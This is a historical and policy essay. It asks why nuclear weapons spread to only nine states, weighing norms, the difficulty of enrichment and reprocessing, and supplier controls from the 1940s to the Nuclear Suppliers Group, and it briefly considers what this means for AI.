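# How norms, production difficulty and supply controls limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and what carries over to AI

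## Nine nuclear-armed states: the question and the three proposed barriers

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The United States built the first ones in 1945. In 2026 nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In the early 1960s, when there were four, American leaders feared there would be several times that number by the 1970s. Three proposed barriers may explain why there were fewer. Leaders may have been held back by a shared expectation that states should not acquire the bomb. The fissile material may have been too hard and too costly to make. Or the states that sold nuclear equipment may have refused to sell enough of it.

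The reasons so few states have nuclear weapons now matter outside nuclear policy too, because people who hope to limit the spread of dangerous AI systems cite the nuclear case as a precedent. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, argued in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that the nuclear case is a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread widely. How well the precedent applies to AI depends on which barrier mattered most, because every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it.

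### The forecasts of 1963

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy argued for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and said he could see a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). A summary of the news conference on the history website Real Time 1960s gives the forecast as ten nuclear nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 if the test-ban talks failed. Kennedy was therefore warning about a world without a treaty, which is a weaker claim than an unconditional prediction. His figure was a total that included the four existing nuclear states, but *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni 2021) gives it as twenty-five new ones.

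Kennedy drew on a secret memorandum that his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had sent him on 12 February. According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), McNamara expected eight more nuclear states by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel) and thought many others could follow as the cost of the weapons fell by a factor of two to five. He also gave reasons why a state might abstain, which include most of the explanations scholars have debated since. Squassoni lists them as cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure, and the hope that the weapons would not spread.

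McNamara attached a table that rated each country on how soon it could test a device and how much it wanted to. The rows below compare some of his ratings, as Lavoy reproduces them, with what happened later.

| State | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | no weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | built a weapon in 1967 |
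| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | no weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | no weapon |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | no weapon |
| Italy | 5–6 | low | no weapon |
| Egypt | over 10 | moderate to high | no weapon |

South Africa has no row in the table, although Lavoy names it among the eight. The motivation column matched later outcomes fairly well. China and Israel were close to a bomb and wanted one, and both had one by 1967. Canada could have tested sooner than any country except China but did not build a weapon. Egypt wanted a weapon but lacked nearly everything needed to make one. India fits least well, but McNamara had attached a condition to its entry, which China met the following year.

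Four months after the memorandum, the US intelligence agencies produced their own assessment, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They also counted eight capable states, with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa, but believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try. Overall, they concluded that there would be no "widespread proliferation" in the next ten years (quoted in the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*). They were correct, as China and Israel acquired weapons in that period and India tested a device about a year after it ended.

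The gloomier forecasters had assumed that any state able to build the bomb would build it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet "resisted the temptation" (quoted by Robichaud in Asterisk), but he was generalising from three cases. The CIA analysts thought political determination and strategic aims would matter more than wealth or technical skill. They wrote that, except for China and Israel, only time and "self-imposed restraints" separated the candidates from some kind of nuclear capability, and they attributed those restraints to opposition at home or abroad, cost, and the lack of a strong positive motive. They wrote this five years before any nonproliferation treaty existed, so the treaty cannot explain the restraint they described. It might explain why the restraint lasted, since they warned that the number of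 nuclear states could rise fast if that restraint gave way.

### The count since

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The United States tested in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel built its first weapon in secret in 1967 and has never openly acknowledged it. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in May 1974. South Africa assembled six bombs during the 1980s. Pakistan announced its arsenal with tests in 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006 after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first five states joined the group in the 19 years to 1964, and the other five did so over the next 42 years.

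South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. Its government halted the programme in 1989 and then dismantled the bombs. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, in return for economic and security assistance.

The number of states that tried to get nuclear weapons, or considered it, is larger and much less certain. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, counts a dozen that seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s on, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the earliest. Argentina and Brazil started programmes in the 1970s that could have led to weapons and renounced them together in 1990. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all ran secret programmes. Any total depends on what counts as pursuit, because a staff study, a research reactor and a finished bomb design are all steps toward a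 weapon. Some states hedge, which means they deliberately build the ability to make a weapon quickly without making one. Robichaud counts about two dozen states that keep some such capability today.

The states that acquired nuclear weapons later were also not the ones early forecasters had watched most closely. The lists of 1963 consisted largely of rich industrial countries, most of which never built nuclear weapons. By January 1966, Lavoy reports, US analysts considered Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa the countries most likely to want weapons in the coming decade, and judged that all three would need "substantial outside help". Pakistan and South Africa did get the bomb, and South Africa was far more capable of building it alone than the analysts had supposed. Technical difficulty alone cannot easily explain this pattern, because the states best able to overcome it mostly did not try.

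### What a weapon requires

The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) lists the minimum a state needs to build a nuclear weapon: a supply of natural uranium, a way to turn it into fissile material, and the skill to design and assemble the device. Producing fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, is the hard step, and no nuclear explosive works without it.

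The uranium route to a bomb requires enrichment. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Both are the same element, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. An enrichment plant has to use the slight difference in their mass, and each pass through a machine achieves so little that the plant must repeat the step many times. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, which is too low for a bomb, but a plant built to make reactor fuel can generally go on to make weapon-grade material.

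The other route uses a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel chemically, which works because plutonium and uranium are different elements. A state can build a smaller plant for reprocessing than for enrichment, but the state needs a reactor first, and the used fuel is intensely radioactive.

Most governments could build a simple nuclear weapon if they had enough fissile material. According to *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a mid-1980s chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a small team of scientists and engineers from a civilian nuclear programme could produce a workable design. The chapter also warns against exaggerating how easy this is, since almost no group outside an organised nuclear programme could do it.

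In 1963 the CIA estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two small weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion and $20–30 million a year afterwards. A programme making 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million up to the first test. France, which also wanted enriched uranium and modern delivery systems, had already spent $2.5 billion, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. These sums were large, but an industrial state could afford them, and the gas centrifuge later made enrichment much cheaper.

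Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants all have civilian uses, so an exporter cannot tell a customer's purpose from what it orders. Safeguards are inspections and accounting, now carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check that nuclear material stays in declared peaceful use. In 1963 safeguards were still mostly terms that a supplier wrote into a sale, and the CIA analysts noticed a gap. India's Canadian-supplied reactor was under safeguards only because it used American heavy water, a liquid that slows neutrons. If India switched to heavy water it produced itself, it could use the reactor to make weapon plutonium without inspections. The analysts thought India could be free of controls in about two years.

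The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made safeguards a general obligation. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons by then promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing, and any member may leave on three months' notice. A member can therefore come very close to building a bomb without breaking the treaty.

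### Barriers, motives and rival explanations

The three barriers act at different points in a government's decision. The nonproliferation norm is the shared expectation that states should not acquire nuclear weapons, which is distinct from the taboo on using them. If the norm works, it changes what leaders want, because they come to expect disgrace from a bomb rather than prestige. The production barrier is the cost, time, industry and skill needed to make fissile material and a weapon. It limits what leaders can build and may deter them from trying. Supply controls are the restrictions that exporting states place on nuclear material, equipment and know-how, and they limit what leaders can buy. These controls depend on the production barrier, because refusing to sell a machine achieves little if the customer can build it at home.

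How well a barrier works also depends on how much states want the bomb. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Sagan (1996) compared three models of that demand. In his security model, states build the bomb to meet a foreign threat, above all a nuclear one, unless a nuclear-armed ally will protect them. Each new arsenal then frightens another state into starting a programme. In his domestic politics model, scientists, military services and politicians who stand to gain from a programme push for it, and they cite a foreign threat to win support. In his norms model, the decision symbolises a state's modernity and identity, and norms can favour either building the bomb or forgoing it. The CIA analysts thought the main purpose of the French bomb was to raise French prestige, so norms could have sped up proliferation before they slowed it down.

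Sagan tested the security model on India. China beat India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so the model predicts that India would rush to build its own or find a protector. It did neither. Prime Minister Shastri opposed a bomb partly because of the cost. Homi Bhabha, who ran the atomic energy commission, lobbied for one and said he could deliver it in 18 months. Shastri settled for research into a "peaceful" explosive, which Bhabha's successor stopped. Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test on the advice of a very small group. Her defence minister heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and her public support, which had been at a record low, rose by a third within a month. Sagan concedes that none of this proves a domestic motive, but it does make the security account look incomplete. Shastri's objection to the cost is also direct evidence that the production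 barrier influenced at least one leader.

Other explanations do not depend on any of the three barriers. A security guarantee, which is a stronger ally's promise to defend a state, removes much of the reason to build a bomb, and the ally can make the promise conditional on not building one. The Soviet Union simply forbade some of its allies to build one, and McNamara's table lists East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia under "USSR prohibits". Sanctions and military force may also have limited the spread. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But force was not always an option. Lavoy writes that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test and asked the Soviet Union about a joint attack, but the Soviet Union refused and the United States dropped the idea.

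Robichaud suspects that the norm mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure, but treats all four as reinforcing one another. They can also conflict. Sagan points out that if the United States reassures an ally by stressing its readiness to use nuclear weapons first, it undercuts the message that such weapons are illegitimate.

Another explanation is that most states never had much reason to want the bomb. Lavoy reports that when US analysts revisited the question in 1985, they concluded that the outlook had improved mainly because these incentives were weaker than their predecessors had believed.

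### What the absence of a bomb can prove

Lack of motive is hard to distinguish from the other explanations because it produces the same visible result. Norway's lack of nuclear weapons fits a strong norm, a high production barrier, tight supply controls or a reliable ally, but it fits equally well with a government that never wanted them. We can learn very little about the barriers from a state that never tried to build a weapon. The barriers may still have mattered, since high enough barriers can lead officials to drop the idea before anyone writes it down.

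Treaty membership has the same defect. Squassoni writes that most observers credit the NPT with the pivotal role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons, and 191 states have joined it. But states that didn't want a bomb gave up little by signing, while Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all had nuclear programmes or ambitions, did not join at first. Members would therefore have been less likely than non-members to build weapons even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind. Historians face a similar difficulty. Sagan complains that scholars too often start from a government's decision and work backwards to the threat, or the easing of a threat, that "must" have caused it.

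The solution is to concentrate on states that wanted a weapon or seriously considered one, and to ask the same questions about each. Did its leaders want the bomb, judging by evidence from the time and not only by later speeches? Could the country make fissile material with its own industry? Could it buy what it could not make? What stopped it, if anything did? A state that wanted the bomb, spent heavily and failed for technical reasons is evidence for the production barrier. Cases where an exporter refused to sell and the buyer had no alternative are evidence for supply controls, while cases where the buyer found another seller are evidence against them. Evidence for the norm requires the rarest kind of case, in which a government had the means to build a bomb and faced a real threat, but held back without an ally or an enemy forcing it to.

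The proposed barriers explain only part of Egypt's case. President Nasser threatened to develop nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when he learned of Israel's activities. Egypt could not make them, and McNamara estimated that it was more than ten years from a test. Lavoy recounts that Nasser then asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused. Production difficulty and the suppliers' refusals explain why Egypt had no nuclear weapons up to that point. But Egypt stopped seeking them only after Israel defeated it in June 1967, and it signed the NPT in July 1968 in the hope that Israel, which has never signed, would do the same.

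## Making fissile material: from the Manhattan Project to the gas centrifuge

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. Most of the money went on fissile material. *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, published by Brookings, lists $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, $390 million for Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, and $74 million for Los Alamos, where physicists designed and assembled the weapons. The two production sites accounted for about 84 per cent of the total and Los Alamos for 4 per cent. Some of the Oak Ridge money paid for a headquarters, utilities and a research laboratory, but even without it the project spent about nineteen dollars on production for each dollar at Los Alamos.

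Part of this expense came from being first. Nobody knew which production method would work, so the project paid for several at once. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants, each using a different method, and the two largest cost $512 million and $478 million. A state that started later could choose one method and already knew that a bomb was possible.

The more expensive of the two plants, K-25, used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through barriers repeatedly. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, on the plant's scale. K-25 employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under a single roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. Very few governments could have paid for such a plant, and any that tried would have struggled to hide it.

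### A smaller machine

In the 1950s most states that wanted fissile material therefore had better prospects with plutonium. Kemp explains why in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (US Army War College, 2014). A basic reactor was fairly simple, and a government could present it as peaceful research. The advanced nuclear countries also sold large research reactors, while nobody yet sold enrichment plants.

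The gas centrifuge removed much of this difference. It separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and each machine is small and cheap to run, so a state can build a plant of whatever size it needs. Soviet scientists perfected the basic machine in 1953, working with Austrians and Germans whom the Red Army had captured. The prisoners went home in 1956 knowing how it worked. In 1957, West Germany hired two of them, American intelligence officers learned of the design by talking to a former prisoner, and Dutch engineers learned of it in a long conversation with one at a conference. The US Atomic Energy Commission then paid Gernot Zippe, one of the former prisoners, to reproduce the machine in America, and the government publicly released his reports.

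American officials soon regretted this. In 1960 John McCone, the commission's chairman, warned that a centrifuge plant would need little power and would be easy to conceal. According to a contractor's report from the period, published by the National Security Archive in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. Officials still expected the builders to face complex technical problems. The United States sent delegations to every Western research programme and persuaded each to classify its work. But the research reports were already circulating, and Kemp counts nine countries with successful programmes within a decade.

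American policy had also given other governments a civilian reason to enrich uranium. To slow the spread of plutonium, the United States promoted power reactors that were poorly suited to making it for weapons. Those reactors ran on enriched uranium, which in practice their owners could buy only from the United States, the Soviet Union or another major weapons state. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared that demand would exceed what it could produce. By then, countries such as Japan, Italy and Australia had begun centrifuge work, citing self-sufficiency. Kemp believes that many of these governments, perhaps most, also understood that centrifuges would give them a latent ability to make weapons.

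### Twenty programmes

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. In his chapter for Sokolski, he reports that seventeen of the twenty began with small, simple machines, and that fourteen, without outside help, developed such machines to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers typically built the prototypes. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, plus or minus 11, to get from the start to a design ready for mass production.

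The American and British centrifuge programmes of 1960 took about 15 months each. Neither had more than 15 technical staff. Kemp says their engineers had modest educations and no earlier knowledge of centrifuges, and used metalworking equipment like that found in a college workshop today. Australia's programme was the slowest, at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six.

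Mass production takes more people than development but less skill. Kemp thinks half a dozen trained engineers and a somewhat larger group of workers who can learn on the job would be enough, and that nearly any country could assemble such a team. In the passage Milan reproduces, Kemp writes that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and could run on one diesel generator. He estimates that the plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

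K-25 alone cost $5.8 billion in 1996 prices, nearly three hundred times Kemp's estimate for a centrifuge plant. The plants differ in scale, since K-25 was built to supply an arsenal and Kemp's would supply one weapon a year. His estimate is also low. He puts the centrifuges themselves at under $10 million, based on the inflation-adjusted price at which a German firm offered a similar machine in 1959, and assumes that this price covered the firm's costs. A government would also have to find uranium, design a weapon and pay for the machines that failed.

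In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, James Acton puts the cost much higher. He thinks a state would probably spend at least a few hundred million dollars to develop enrichment on a meaningful scale, whether it worked alone or from stolen designs. The two estimates are compatible because Acton includes the cost of learning how to enrich, while Kemp prices a small plant for a state that already has a working machine. Even Acton's minimum is a small fraction of what K-25 cost, and most governments could afford it if they wanted a weapon badly enough.

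### From reactor fuel to weapon material

Uranium for a bomb is about 90 per cent uranium-235, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. Reactor fuel is only 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, but enriching uranium to that level takes a larger share of the work of making bomb material than the percentages suggest.

The nuclear industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units. A large power reactor consumes tonnes of fuel, so it needs more than 100,000 units a year. A weapon needs only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which take about 5,000 units to produce. That figure assumes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's threshold for one weapon. Acton notes that some experts consider this threshold too high even for a beginner's first design. A plant just big enough to supply one power reactor could do enough separative work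 in a year for about twenty weapons.

The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort because most of the unwanted atoms are removed then. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant must raise that to one in 25, which means removing about 115 unwanted atoms for each uranium-235 atom it keeps. Only about 24 unwanted atoms then remain, and removing nearly all of them brings the uranium to weapon grade. This count is a simplification, because some uranium-235 always ends up in the waste and the work is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed. Measured in separative work, roughly three-quarters of the effort is already done at 4 per cent, which is why diplomats watch stocks of partly enriched uranium, such as Iran's, so closely.

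A secret plant can be small because making one weapon a year takes only about a twentieth of the enrichment capacity that serves one reactor. Kemp adds, in the chapter for Sokolski, that a government that seized a multinational enrichment plant on its own soil might produce enough highly enriched uranium for weapons within days. For such a government, the production barrier would be almost gone before it decided to build a bomb, and inspectors would have very little time to react.

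### Did the barrier disappear?

Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". He reasons that the machines a state needs for a first weapon have barely changed, while the skills and tools of ordinary industry have improved for half a century. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he does not want to abolish export controls, which he thinks still restrict access to high-performance centrifuges and other ways of making fissile material.

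Kemp's history has some weaknesses as evidence for so broad a claim. It covers twenty countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so it shows that states can succeed but not how often they fail. Many of these countries, including Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Netherlands, were rich and industrialised. To extend the result to developing countries, Kemp has to assume that a modern workshop in a poor country can match a good one from the 1960s. That is plausible for the equipment, but less certain for the people and institutions around it. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, who, as heads of national programmes, had an obvious reason to play down foreign help.

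The most worrying cases are disputed. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the same history, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to foreign suppliers instead. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran had their own programmes before outside help arrived and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Neither view is easy to prove, because once a government decides to buy centrifuges, there is no further evidence of whether it could have built them.

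The more fundamental objection came in 1995, when the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which documents and drawings do not convey. If designers retired without training successors, the world would still have their papers but would lose much of their ability, and in that sense, they suggested, nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". On this view, the barrier never disappears entirely, because each new state must relearn part of the craft even when the information is public.

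Alexander Montgomery applies the argument to centrifuges in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. A team that receives a design does not learn the reasons for its materials and dimensions, so it makes mistakes it cannot easily diagnose. Pakistan, working from stolen and incomplete drawings, took about six years to reach a working design, compared with two for the average independent programme. Montgomery attributes this delay largely to missing skill and weak industry, while Kemp stresses that the stolen design was much harder to build than the simple machine most countries started with.

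The early history of the centrifuge gives MacKenzie and Spinardi some support, because the knowledge first travelled with people. Even the United States and Britain, which succeeded quickly, had help. The United States had already employed one of the returned prisoners to reproduce the Soviet machine, and it passed the technology to Britain in the same year that the British programme began. But Kemp reports that almost all the countries that followed, including India and Brazil, based their research on the published American reports. If he is right that most of them needed no foreign help, their engineers acquired the missing skill through trial and error, in about two years on average. A lack of tacit knowledge would then have delayed a competent team but not stopped it.

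That conclusion applies to basic centrifuges, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about the weapons themselves. A team can run a centrifuge, watch it fail and try again in private, which it cannot do with a nuclear explosion. This may not matter much for a simple first weapon, since the National Academies thought a small team from a civilian programme could produce a workable design. Tacit knowledge probably matters more for making a warhead small enough for a missile, which Montgomery lists among the tasks where complexity makes errors likely.

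Kemp accepts that one difficulty remains, because a state must be able to run a research programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their political and bureaucratic institutions, but expects this to stop only a small subset of future proliferators. Montgomery questions whether that subset is small, because researchers have found that personalised dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often. If so, the average for all twenty programmes is a poor guide to how the states most likely to try would fare. The barrier could be high for a ruler who wants to cross it even if it was low for Sweden or Japan, which did not want to.

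Kemp's date is therefore too early for some states, but it is hard to dispute for industrial countries. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. Of the ten states that have made nuclear weapons, only Pakistan produced its first from centrifuge-enriched uranium, although the technology had reached many others by then. The cost of fissile material may explain why few countries had the bomb in 1960, but it cannot explain why so many that could make the material by 1990 still have no bomb today.

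### Lasers, 3D printing and AI

Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper than diffusion had, but laser enrichment, which uses lasers to separate the isotopes, has not made it easier again. Acton recounts that an American laser programme ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. General Electric bought the rights to an Australian process called Silex in 2006 and claimed that a Silex plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant in September 2012. More than three years later, when Acton wrote, the company had still not decided whether to build it.

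Acton worries less about this particular plant than about how the government reached its decision. A smaller plant that used less power might be harder to detect, and commercial success might encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment themselves. But a refusal might have pushed the Australian company to take its process elsewhere. Acton does not claim to know which risk was greater, but he objects that nobody in government tried to find out. The commission considered only whether the company would protect classified information. It left everything else to the rest of the executive branch, which ignored it. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the company, and it was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

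Specialists disagree about whether newer tools, above all AI, will lower the production barrier further. Montgomery expects little net change, and his main example is 3D printing. A file that describes a centrifuge part is easy to copy, but the user still needs a suitable machine, special powders and considerable skill, and export controls already cover some of the powders. He knows of no evidence that 3D printing has so far made anyone more likely to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He also expects other states to respond, as they did when they tightened export controls after earlier lapses. He thinks AI could speed up the design of centrifuge parts but could equally help analysts find the sites where a state is making them.

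David Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, are more alarmed. They describe a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon and technologies that help others detect the attempt. They argue that AI speeds up the first group because it can substitute for knowledge a state lacks. They simulate the race with a mathematical model in which the enabling technologies improve along a logistic curve (slowly, then fast, then levelling off) while detection improves in occasional steps. As the gap between the two widens, inspectors become less certain of what they would detect. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments may have to regulate the enabling technologies as well as watch for their use.

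Montgomery wrote his essay before Allison and Herzog's article appeared, but the two positions conflict. If much of the necessary skill is tacit, as Montgomery holds, access to more information helps only a little. But if AI can stand in for an experienced colleague, it weakens that obstacle. Neither side has measured this. Allison and Herzog chose the growth curves in their model, and their simulations show what would follow if those curves were right. Montgomery discusses AI mostly as software that sorts news articles and satellite images, so his essay is of little help in judging a system that can advise an engineer.

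Kemp and Montgomery also differ on how easily a state could hide a centrifuge plant. Kemp stresses that such plants give off few signs detectable from a distance, and that the Soviet Union ran its first large one for 34 years before the United States learned of it. Montgomery answers that analysts probably found a covert North Korean site by its heat, and that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would be just as warm as one full of conventionally made ones.

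If Kemp is right, a well-organised industrial state can already make fissile material without AI, so AI would change little about its production. Any large effect would have to come from helping to hide programmes or find them. A badly organised state has more to gain from technical advice, and its engineers might use an AI system to work out why their machines keep breaking. They would still need cooperation between rival agencies and a ruler willing to support the work for years, and Kemp's account of Libya suggests that a programme can fail without them.

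## Restricting the market: the uranium purchases of the 1940s and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Both routes to fissile material begin with natural uranium, so in 1944 the United States and Britain began trying to buy as much of the world's supply as they could. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still exists, and agreed to limit what they would sell, especially enrichment and reprocessing plants.

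### Buying up the ore

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, first had to find out where the uranium was. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war because, as the historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, industry used it mainly as a yellow pigment. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves set up a secret survey whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries.

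In June 1944 the two governments created the Combined DevelopmentRust, chaired by Groves, to buy ore and mining rights. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts his deposits for the Trust at $37.5 million by 1947, about 2 per cent of what the bomb project had cost by the end of 1945. In its first year the Trust bought some 1,560 tonnes of ore from the Belgian Congo. Belgium then gave it exclusive rights to the output of the main Congolese mine, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

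Thorium interested Groves because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, another explosive material, but it mattered less than uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, notes that thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction unless uranium starts it. A country without uranium therefore could not turn its thorium into explosive material.

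In December 1945 Groves summed up the results in a secret letter to the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). He wrote that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it, and about 65 per cent of the thorium. The uranium figure covered only current production, though later writers, including Gordin, often give it as 97 per cent of all known uranium. The Trust had much less control over ore that others might mine later. Sweden held 40 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits that a country could develop soon. The Soviet Union and Argentina held 65 per cent of the poorer deposits that a country could mine if it was prepared to wait ten years and ignore the cost. Groves told Patterson that complete control was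 impossible.

He still expected a long American monopoly. In the autumn of 1945, according to Gordin, he gave three estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb: up to ten years, then 5 to 20, then 15 to 20 if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1948, according to the website War on the Rocks, he wrote that the Soviet Union would have needed a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints in 1945. He based these forecasts at least as much on his low opinion of Soviet industry and engineers as on the ore. American intelligence analysts were less optimistic and in October 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a CIA history. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

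The shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet programme. Robynne Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021) reports that in spring 1945 the secret police, who ran the mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore. Nearly all the known deposits were scattered across Central Asia, and most were poor. Mellor writes that lack of uranium stalled the bomb project in the first years after the war, and Gordin also lists it among the main causes of delay.

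The Soviet Union got some of the uranium it needed from defeated Germany and Austria. Soviet scientists followed the army into both countries in 1945 and searched the laboratories. Pavel Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, records that the team in Vienna found nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal. Soviet industry had produced its first kilogram only the previous autumn. The teams in Germany found far more, which the Soviets themselves said saved them at least a year.

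A longer-term supply came from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, the only important source known during the war that Groves had not secured. The Red Army occupied the mines in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote to Patterson, Czechoslovakia secretly agreed to sell all its uranium to the Soviet Union. Zeman suggests in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that Soviet officials may have copied the terms from the Trust's agreement with Belgium, which their spies had seen. Prospectors then found Europe's richest deposits, unknown in August 1945, just across the border in the Soviet zone of Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet-controlled mines were producing enough uranium for an industrial programme by 1948.

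The Trust could buy only the uranium that people had already found, and they had found little because they had little reason to search until the bomb gave every large government one. Groves had also assumed that cost would stop the Soviet Union from mining its own ore, which he thought unusable unless "costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin ignored the cost and sent prisoners to the mines. The purchases probably delayed the Soviet bomb, but by much less than Groves had hoped, and no later government could expect to keep uranium scarce.

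### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

Reactors and reprocessing plants were more promising to control because few countries could build them, but those countries were keen to sell. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe gives the fullest account of this trade in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She traces it to the early 1950s, when Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden all had enough expertise to export and expected the superpowers to worry about the bomb.

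In 1946 the United States passed a law barring nuclear exports, even to its wartime partners. President Eisenhower reversed course in December 1953 and announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear help if they gave up the bomb. The Soviet Union soon offered something similar. Each government reasoned that if somebody was going to sell India or Romania a reactor, it was better to be the seller, so that it could set the terms and monitor the buyer. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was supposed to check how buyers used what they got, but members could refuse its inspectors.

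India benefited from this competition. Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, let each supplier know that others were interested. France had offered a research reactor in 1951, so Britain supplied designs for a better one in 1955. That July, while American officials were arranging an American reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow and then kept them uncertain about what he had agreed there. Canada supplied a larger reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided ten tons of heavy water to run it. An American firm, Vitro International, helped design India's first reprocessing plant, apparently without needing an export licence.

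These gave India the whole plutonium route, and it produced its first plutonium in 1964. Its May 1974 test used material from the same facilities. India had refused international safeguards on its imports and accepted only separate agreements with each supplier, so it could claim to have kept its promises by calling the test a peaceful explosion.

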